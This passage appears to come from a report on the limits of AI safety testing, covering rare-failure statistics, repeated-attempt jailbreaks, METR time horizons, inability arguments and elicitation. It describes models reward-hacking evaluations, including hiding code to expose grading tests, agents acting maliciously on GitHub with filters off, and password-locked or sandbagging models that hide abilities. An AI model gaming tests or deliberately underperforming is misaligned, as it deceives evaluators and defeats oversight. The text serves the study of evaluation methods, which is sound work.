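More common failures are easier to measure. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so around four million miles without an injury would show that a car's injury rate is no higher. Testers can therefore make a useful claim about injuries years before they can make one about deaths. Similarly, 300 trials of an AI model without a failure may be enough when the failure is a minor nuisance and a 1% rate is acceptable.

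RAND's calculation assumes that the cars and the way people use them stay the same. If a manufacturer changes the software during testing, the earlier miles count fully only if the change did not affect safety.

### Why AI tests are worse placed

A car company can test its cars on ordinary roads, but an AI evaluator usually has a small set of tasks and runs each of them many times, so the runs are not independent. Suppose the evaluator runs ten tasks 100 times each and sees no failures. If all 1,000 runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.3%. But if the model always fails on 2% of the tasks that users might bring and never on the rest, ten tasks chosen at random would miss that 2% about 82% of the time, however often the evaluator repeated them. In this extreme case, repeating a task adds no information, so there are only ten independent trials and the 95%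 upper limit is 26%.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked several small open-weight models harmful questions, then reworded each question 25 times without trying to trick the model. For one question, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in eight million tries. For the riskiest rewording, the estimate was 28%. An evaluator who asked the original question a million times would probably have seen no harmful answers and would have learned almost nothing about the risk from the reworded one.

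The rule of three also requires test inputs that resemble those in real use, which is hard to achieve when some users are attackers. Attackers search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards and can share the ones that work, so a prompt that would turn up once in a billion ordinary conversations may become common within days. A failure rate measured on ordinary users doesn't account for that increase.

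AI models also have so many users that very rare failures happen regularly. Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day. If one response in a million is harmful, a billion queries will produce about a thousand harmful responses. The table shows how many failures could remain even after a test finds none, assuming the trials are independent and represent real use.

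| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Whether a thousand failures are acceptable depends on how much harm they would cause. Rude replies would do little damage, but working instructions for a weapon could be catastrophic.

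*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes some progress at OpenAI on making test inputs realistic. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then counts various kinds of misbehaviour, and these counts are used to forecast the rates after release. Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, though, they were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates had barely changed. The worst forecast for that model was 21 times too low.

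This method is a real improvement for common misbehaviour, and outside evaluators can use it with public chat records, although the forecasts are then less accurate. It helps much less with rare failures. With about 700,000 conversations, the team could reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of them. This threshold is about seven times the rule-of-three limit, because the team assumed that its audit might need ten examples to notice a problem and allowed for as many as ten new problems at once. Misbehaviour at that rate would occur about 30,000 times in a billion conversations. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

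### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent try. An evaluator with time for only 50 tries will see no success about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). But a user who fails can usually try again, and a user who makes 200 tries will succeed at least once about 87% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.866).

To show with 95% confidence that a user who tries 200 times has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, the evaluator would need nearly 12,000 test runs with no successes. Repeated tries help only if the user can recognise a success. This is often easy in hacking, where an attack either gets into the target computer or doesn't. In biology, checking each answer might take weeks in a laboratory, so 200 tries would be much less useful.

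Angell and colleagues tested how often five models gave harmful answers when asked the same 313 harmful questions repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. For the safest of the five models, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

These figures may be too high, because another AI model judged which answers were harmful, and even a very good judge will make mistakes over 10,000 answers to each question. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, and its mistakes were spread evenly, 63% of the questions would appear to produce a harmful answer even if none did. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. The general pattern is still convincing, since some questions produced harmful answers far more than once.

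The 1% example also assumes that every task has the same success rate, but in practice the rates vary. If 1% of tasks succeed every time and the rest never do, the average is still 1%, but repeating the tasks produces no new successes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each harmful question its own success rate and describes the spread of rates with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. In this model, the share of questions that have never produced a harmful answer after N tries falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α) when N is large. When many questions have success rates close to zero, α is small and the share falls slowly.

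One study used 100 tries per question to predict what share of questions would produce a harmful answer within 1,000 tries. Its predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. In the same study, one attack method did worse than another on a single try but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single tries can mislead a developer about which attack is more dangerous. The curve used for the predictions applies only to the questions, attack method and model it was fitted to, so an evaluator would have to fit it again for a new attack.

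### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Since nobody can run billions of tests, some researchers try to extrapolate from a few hundred or a few thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from the fact that a model may answer a question safely and still have some chance of answering it harmfully. This chance, which the paper calls the elicitation probability, might be 0.1% for one question and 0.00001% for another. Researchers can estimate it by asking the same question many times or, for one specific harmful answer, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

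The method converts each question's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and keeps only the ten highest scores, which belong to the riskiest questions. It plots these scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. In a test of 1,000 questions, for example, the highest score represents the riskiest question in a thousand. Extreme value theory, which is also used to predict record floods, suggests that under fairly general conditions these points will lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of the score for the riskiest question in 100,000.

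To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 questions about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. When they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample sizes, 72% were.

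An error margin of a factor of ten is good for such a difficult problem, but it is wide for a safety decision. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and those errors would give a developer false confidence. Most of the tests concerned the probability of a specific harmful sentence, although a smaller experiment that looked for useful instructions in any wording also gave promising results.

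Later work has made the probabilities easier to measure. Angell and colleagues make a less safe version of a model by altering its internal activity, collect harmful answers from it, and correct for how much more common the change made them. If the less safe version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, for which the rule of three would require 30,000 clean trials. But the method requires the model's weights, which developers of closed models rarely give to outside evaluators.

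In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measure rare behaviour using only prompts and the model's replies. They find the prompts that produce the worst behaviour in an initial sample, search similar prompts for even worse behaviour, and repeat. If each of three stages keeps the worst tenth, the final group represents one prompt in a thousand. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for extremely long replies, which waste computing power, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. Because their prompts come from a mathematical procedure and not from users, they describe their results as reference measures for comparing models and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

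All these methods get more information from each trial than the rule of three does, but they rely on assumptions to do so. Jones and colleagues assume that the test questions come from the same source as the questions people will ask after release, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. They checked their forecasts only on samples up to a thousand times as large as the test. They expect that the same extrapolation could extend to billions of queries, which is too many to check in practice. Such forecasts are also hard to grade. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes better ways to score estimates of probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, a range in which ordinary sampling would require too many samples to be practical.

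Butler and Finelli objected to this kind of extrapolation in 1993 because a statistical model may be accurate for moderately rare failures and wrong for extremely rare ones, and no feasible experiment would reveal the error. Their objection is decisive against using a forecast as the only evidence that a catastrophic failure will almost never happen, but much weaker against using one as a warning. If an AI model is forecast to start giving out dangerous instructions after 100,000 queries, the developer can look for the riskiest questions and strengthen its safeguards before release. If the forecast was too pessimistic, the developer has lost some time. A reassuring forecast is riskier to act on, because an attacker may write a question unlike any of the 900 on which it was based.

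## What a success shows and what a failure shows

If a model breaks into a test server, testers have found at least one way to get it to do that. Evaluators call this a lower bound on the model's ability, because the model can do at least that much and may be able to do more. An upper bound, a level of ability that the model has been shown not to exceed, is much harder to establish, because testers would have to cover every way of using the model, including prompts and tools that nobody has invented yet.

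*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that evaluations can establish firm but narrow lower bounds on a model's abilities. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test correctly, testers can expect a similar score on other questions from the same set. But the model may do much better on the problems hackers work on, which don't come from a test set. A developer's safeguards therefore have to handle at least the abilities demonstrated in tests, but the tests don't show how much more the safeguards need to handle.

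Even rare successes can matter. If a model's attack succeeds on 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $5, a success costs $250 on average, which many criminals could afford. For this reason, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

### When a success is not genuine

A lower bound on a model's capability is only as reliable as the successes it is based on. The most common worry with recent models is reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the task or scoring instead of doing the work the test was meant to measure. The effect of reward hacking is easiest to see in METR's time horizons.

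To estimate a time horizon, METR first works out how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set. One task, which the newsletter Understanding AI describes, is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, and it takes a human programmer about eight hours. METR then runs the model on the tasks and, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results. The curve has this form:

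P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, and β sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half. The model may finish tasks of that length much faster than an expert.

METR first estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, meaning it had not done the tasks in the intended way. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

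The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimate depended heavily on how METR scored its cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the estimate that counted cheating as success also lies beyond the range in which METR considers its method reliable.

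Counting every cheat as a failure may produce too low a score, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. A cheat can also be good evidence of hacking ability, since it can involve finding and exploiting a bug in the testing software. METR thinks the prompts in its own setup influence how often models cheat, so evaluators may be able to prevent some cheating.

Contamination can also produce false successes. If the answer was in the model's training data, or the model can find it online during the test, a correct response may show only that the model remembered it or looked it up. Broken tasks can make scores too high or too low. A software project's history may still contain the official fix, which the model can copy. But a missing file can make a task impossible, and a grader may require details that the instructions never mentioned. Refusals also look like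 failures unless testers record them separately.

Evaluators can deal with most of these problems by reading samples of what the model did, writing new tasks and keeping them private, and checking whether the model recites details of a task before it has begun. Successes that pass these checks are good evidence that the model can do those particular tasks. A time horizon is less direct evidence, because it summarises results from many tasks with a curve that may not fit well. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

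### The inability argument

When a model fails a dangerous task, its developer would like to conclude that the model is too weak to be dangerous. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument. The argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if someone removed all its safeguards. A developer could use it in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

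In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through an inability argument for hacking. They break the main claim into narrower claims until evidence can support each one, and they add "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. Their main example is a person without technical skills who uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model doesn't make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice. Together, the two papers suggest that such an argument needs five premises.

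The developer must have listed the threats that matter. Goemans and colleagues define each threat by the attacker, the method and the target. They would test at least the easiest threats, because a model that can't help with a simple attack probably can't help with a sophisticated one. But models have uneven skills. Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, yet it occasionally misunderstood nuanced instructions. Developers also can't list attacks of a kind nobody has seen, and governments keep some known methods secret. If a threat is missing from the list, a model can fail every test and still help with that threat. Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will miss some threats, and ask only that testers be good enough at finding threats compared with the people and AI systems that might cause harm.

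The proxy tasks must be necessary steps towards the harm. When testers use capture-the-flag exercises in place of an attack on a real power grid, the argument works only if a model that can't do the exercises also can't help with the attack. Some proxies clearly don't meet this requirement. One example from Clymer and colleagues is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The task stands in for the danger that a model will survive on the internet and build up money and power. But a model that couldn't open the account might earn money in another way, so failing the task doesn't rule out the danger.

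The pass mark also has to be right. Goemans and colleagues recommend measuring how non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only internet search, so that testers know which scores would matter in practice. They also warn that commercial pressure gives evaluators a reason to choose tasks the model does badly on.

An easy proxy task is often the best one for an inability argument. A model that can't answer basic questions about virology is very unlikely to guide someone through making a virus. A model that fails an extremely hard virology exam might still manage it, since the real task may not require so much knowledge. Passing the hard exam might be cause for alarm, but passing the basic questions is not much of one. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and evaluators have to rely on hard ones, where a failure is less reassuring.

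A failure shows that a model lacks an ability only if elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance, was adequate. Otherwise, a low score may reflect the testers' effort more than the model's ability. Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model on human demonstrations of the task, and they consider failure after such training strong evidence of inability.

The model must not have held back. Deliberately doing badly in a test, known as sandbagging, could make any of the other evidence misleading. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, and that it mattered less for misuse than for models that might pursue their own aims.

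The conclusion also depends on the released system not gaining the ability later. Users may connect the model to better tools, and the model may learn from new information or further training. If it gains the ability, a conclusion that was right on the day of the test may be wrong a few months later. A developer can keep testing a model after release and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous, but Goemans and colleagues note that a developer can't effectively take an open-weight model offline, because other people have copies.

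All five premises have to be true. If each had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). For a 95% chance overall, each premise would need about a 99% chance. Nobody knows the real figures. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false and suggest adding probabilities in later work. They also assume some claims without evidence, such as that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test would understate a model's ability. If any premise is false, the tests haven't shown that the model is safe, though it may still be safe.

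### Can a test set an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart argue mainly that testers have no principled way to know when they have got the best performance out of a model. Better software around GPT-4 Turbo, for example, raised its success rate at exploiting one type of flaw from 5% to 71%. They add that models can learn from material in a conversation, so a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might succeed once a user supplies what it lacks. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. They think more thorough testing can't remove this limit, since testers see only how a model behaves in the situations they create.

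Barnett and Thiergart are right that failures alone can't prove a strict upper bound on a model's abilities, but a failure can still be useful evidence. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If their test would detect the ability 80% of the time, a failure reduces that chance to about 5%. If the test would detect it only 30% of the time, a failure reduces the chance to about 15%. A failure is stronger evidence when the test was more likely to detect the ability if the model had it. This is compatible with Barnett and Thiergart's position that a failure is not strong evidence "on its own".

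To assess misuse, a developer needs to bound only what likely attackers could get the model to do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle establish this more modest bound. The evaluators would have to be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. They might manage this with advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it on dangerous tasks. Most of these advantages disappear if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

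This kind of bound holds only against a stated attacker. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match hostile governments, whose best abilities are secret. They judge that the evaluations of 2024 fell short of the standard even for misuse. The approach also helps little with a model that acts on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human had drawn out.

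A safety margin is more promising when a model is weak. Testers can give the model easier versions of a dangerous task and see where it begins to fail. If it manages only the simplest version, better prompts or tools will probably not be enough to make it dangerous. Clymer and colleagues cite GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, as a model that was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting thresholds low enough that a model scoring below them would still not be dangerous if an attacker got better results from it than the testers did.

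Barnett and Thiergart doubt that easier tasks will always give a warning, because the same improvement might bring the easier ability and the dangerous one at once. This is a good reason to distrust a small margin, but a much weaker reason to distrust a large one. The more serious problem is that the margin shrinks as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong but unlikely to work for very capable models. They expect an AI that could automate half of all cognitive tasks to have some dangerous abilities, such as making enough money on the internet to pay for copies of itself.

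Developers can support a test result with evidence from trends. If each model in a series has been slightly better than the last, a sudden jump is unlikely, and a modest test result is easier to believe. Barnett and Thiergart object that a breakthrough can interrupt a trend. Even without a breakthrough, steady progress will eventually carry some model over any fixed threshold.

### From "ruled out" to "cannot rule out"

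When a model is far below a capability threshold, evaluators can rule out the dangerous ability with a few easy tests, even if their elicitation is mediocre. Closer to the threshold, the same conclusion depends on every premise of the inability argument. Once a model passes most of the hardest tasks available, the tests provide little more than a lower bound on its ability. Evaluators may then be unable to rule out the dangerous ability, but that doesn't mean the model has crossed the threshold. METR's evaluations went through much of this progression in about a year.

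In late 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The result was on trend, and METR had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks from automated AI R&D or from a model copying itself and operating outside human control. It therefore considered the new model a low-risk improvement.

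A four-week project takes about 160 working hours, almost 60 times the estimated horizon, so the horizon would have to double about six times to reach that length. This would take about two years at one doubling every four months, the rate that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's original chart. This estimate of the margin is rough, and the true margin may have been larger, because METR did not set a threshold at 160 hours and a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable.

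Much of that margin had disappeared by March 2026. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Reaching 160 hours would take a little more than three doublings from 16 hours, or about one and a half from 55.

The model was also near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. That month, a METR researcher predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the organisation might struggle to write software tasks hard enough to measure the best models through the end of the year. AI agents had already done some precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser.

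In METR's June evaluation, Mythos 5 did too well on the 38 hard software tasks for them to set an upper bound on its capabilities. METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to set one through testing alone. It still concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

That conclusion relied on several weaker pieces of evidence. On a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about how to measure success and which information to prioritise. Its overall results were consistent with a roughly on-trend improvement, and Anthropic provided a small amount of information that also suggested this. METR said that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

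Anthropic reported that the effect of its new models on its own AI research was in line with current trends, and that METR's findings were consistent with this assessment. But by September, METR was relying mainly on information from Anthropic and on background trends to assess Mythos 5.1, so the agreement provides less independent support than it appears to.

Anthropic's assessment relied heavily on a single index that summarises a model's capabilities. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, observes that Anthropic used this index to judge both whether the previous model had accelerated AI progress and whether the new model would accelerate it much more. A score on the recent trend is reassuring on both points only if the trend itself has not become steeper.

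METR was more hesitant about Mythos 5.2. On 23 September, it thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI R&D but said that it was uncertain. It again used a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher, along with the model's strong performance on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. When METR published these observations in November, it directed readers to its newer assessment of the whole company, which drew on much more internal information.

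The internal information made a difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought that those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR's assessment of the whole company found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

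Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its policy for dramatic acceleration due to AI, while Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it has already met it. The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

METR has also tried to write harder tests. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models and reports that their capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

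These failures are evidence that current models can't take over all of AI research, which requires judgement as well as programming. OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on real work assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks, although people disagree about why. A model may therefore be less useful in practice than its successes on neat, automatically graded tasks suggest.

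But the margin is shrinking here too. METR rates recent models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier the best models were "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The case for inability now depends largely on judgement and open-ended research, the skills evaluators find hardest to measure.

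A developer that can no longer rule out an ability can assume that the model has it and rely on safeguards. Clymer and colleagues expected this change. They call the new argument, that the model can't cause a catastrophe given the restrictions around it, a control argument. But the developer still has to show that something is impossible, since neither attackers nor the model itself must be able to get past the restrictions. This argument needs the same premises as before, and testers must again argue from their own failed attempts.

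The testers may be in a better position this time. They know how the safeguards work, can try many attacks quickly, and can use AI to help. The developer can also fix any weakness they find. These advantages matter only while the developer keeps the model's weights secure, because anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the safeguards.

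## How hard the testers tried to draw the capability out

When a model fails a test, how much the failure proves depends on elicitation, which is the effort to draw out the model's capability. The table lists the main techniques, roughly from weakest to strongest, and the access each requires. Tokens are the short chunks of text a model reads and writes, and evaluators count them to measure how much work the model has done.

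| Technique | What testers do | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Reword the instructions, add worked examples, or ask the model to reason before it answers | The interface that ordinary customers use |
| Harness and tools | Give the model software for running code, keeping notes and recovering from mistakes | The ordinary interface, plus time to build and adjust the software |
| More attempts and tokens | Let the model try more often or work for longer | The ordinary interface, a larger budget and permission for heavy use |
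| Removing refusals | Test a version that doesn't turn down dangerous requests | A special version from the developer, or the model's weights |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on the task itself | The weights, or a training service that the developer runs |

The order is rough because each technique removes a different obstacle. Clearer instructions help a model that has misunderstood the task, and a better harness helps one that loses track of a long job, but neither does much for a model that refuses to try.

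### Prompts and harnesses

Glazunov and Brand (2024), who worked in Google's security research team Project Zero, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one class of software flaws from 5% to 71%. They started from a published test in which the model saw a whole program and had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. They then let the model reason, look through the code, run small programs and check its answers. The model is long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it separates the effect of the harness from the effect of extra attempts.

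The score reached 100% with the new harness and ten attempts. When Glazunov and Brand repeated the original test, the score was only 20% with twenty attempts. An evaluator who kept the old set-up and just ran more attempts would still have badly underestimated the model.

A harness helps only if the model is good enough to use it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, scored 21% after twenty attempts with the new harness and 19% without it. Gemini 1.5 Flash at first scored 26% after twenty attempts, but it reached as much as 72% when the researchers added a sentence stating plainly what it had to do. Its low score came largely from misunderstanding the task, which a tester could easily have mistaken for a lack of skill.

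Harnesses matter for newer models too. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 does better on long hacking exercises when the harness uses compaction, which preserves the important details of earlier work as the session grows. The company now advises outside evaluators on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This should prevent some very weak tests, but it makes the evaluators more dependent on the developer's knowledge of its own product.

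### Larger budgets

Besides starting again after a failure, testers can let each attempt run longer. Every evaluation limits tokens, steps, time or money. Until recently, raising the limit made little difference because most models got stuck early and wasted the rest. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found that this had changed by November 2025. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

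AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here a is a constant and b is the gain from each doubling of the budget. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The second budget is about 4.6 doublings larger, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the rise must eventually stop, but the formula doesn't predict where.

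At the 50-million-token limit, a single run cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Running 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000 at the average price. An attacker who cares about only one target could spend the whole $10,000 on it, so an expensive test can still involve less effort per task than a real attack.

Larger token budgets also helped on AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack in many steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under a particular harness and budget, rather than as the most the model can do.

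A fixed token budget is especially misleading for long tasks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* describes a later AISI study, which found that AI agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert one minute, millions on a one-hour task, and billions on a one-week task. On hacking tasks, the best models had a time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also looked faster at the larger budget, with the horizon doubling every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91.

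Extra tokens don't help on every task. On a medical benchmark, every model in the study stopped improving within the standard budget. AISI thinks larger budgets help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. It also notes that METR's results suggest some software tasks may stop benefiting at high budgets. A modest token budget could therefore be closer to adequate for biology, where checking an answer may require a laboratory, than for hacking.

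Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to keep a low token limit. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that, according to AISI's researchers, models would succeed too often without the cap for them to calculate time horizons reliably. A cap helps evaluators compare models over several years, but the results understate what an attacker could achieve without one. Models given the same number of tokens may also cost different amounts to run. The blog post *How good is Mythos?* points out that GPT-5.5 is about four to five times cheaper per token than Claude Mythos Preview, so the same money buys much more work from GPT-5.5.

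### Removing refusals

An inability argument has to hold "even absent any safeguards", as Goemans and colleagues put it, so testers need a version of the model that performs as well as it can.

For this reason, AISI runs its cyber tests with the developers' filters against hacking requests turned off, which it describes as common practice. This carries risks. In one evaluation with the filters off and internet access on, AI agents took malicious actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub confirmed that some of these actions broke its terms of service, and AISI had to help GitHub remove what the agents had left behind.

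Testers without access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse can try to get past refusals with prompting, but the answers may still be weaker than the model is capable of. They then can't easily tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's ability or the remaining effects of its safety training.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested elicitation techniques on abilities they had hidden themselves. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The model's score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

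Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of correct answers, worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often recovered ability in other subjects, even those with different passwords.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model that made many mistakes, the locked model came to outperform it but often stayed far below its own real ability, however many examples it was given. This is a serious problem for testing abilities that exceed those of the people writing the examples.

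Testers who can recognise a good answer but can't write one may still be able to use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training rewards the successful ones. Greenblatt and colleagues used this method to recover most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism. It did worse on maths, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

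*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set two teams against each other. One team prepared five models. Two of them hid abilities, and several had odd habits, such as switching languages, meant to mislead the other team. The second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were hiding something, and it judged only one of the five correctly. It was confident that only one model, Cedar, was fit to deploy, but Cedar was hiding abilities on many tasks.

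The team tried a range of prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. This method caused many of its errors, because some of the harmless models improved more than Cedar did. With permission to train the models and another 80 person-hours, the team caught Cedar but still judged only two of the five models correctly.

Training was much better at recovering hidden abilities than this result suggests. In both models, repeated training on one correct answer to a task was enough to bring out the full hidden ability on that task. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking tasks where the second model, Oak, was underperforming. A check after the contest showed that it would have raised Oak's score on those tasks by about 35 percentage points. The password raised the score by only 13, so the training probably taught Oak something new as well as recovering its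 hidden ability.

Training sometimes improved the harmless models too, which made it hard to tell which models had been underperforming deliberately. That matters less in a test of hazardous capabilities. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should use the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the tasks being tested, even though this won't reliably reveal deliberate underperformance.

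Teaching the models not to refuse raised none of their scores. Training on one task helped with others for Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but did almost nothing for Oak, which underperformed only at hacking. An evaluator who trains a model on harmless tasks in the hope of revealing dangerous abilities could easily miss one.

According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several techniques on password-locked models and found that those based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective. Jang and colleagues also trained models to resist reinforcement learning. It failed to recover abilities from some of them, but supervised fine-tuning on correct examples succeeded.

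These experiments are strong evidence that fine-tuning can draw out hidden abilities when good examples exist. They are weaker evidence that it would work on abilities a model hides to serve its own goals. The password lock is a simple switch that researchers added to a finished model, and it may be easier to undo than hiding behavior that arose during the original training. When Greenblatt and colleagues built the lock into a small model from the start, they needed two to four times as many examples to undo it.

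### The worst an attacker could do with an open model

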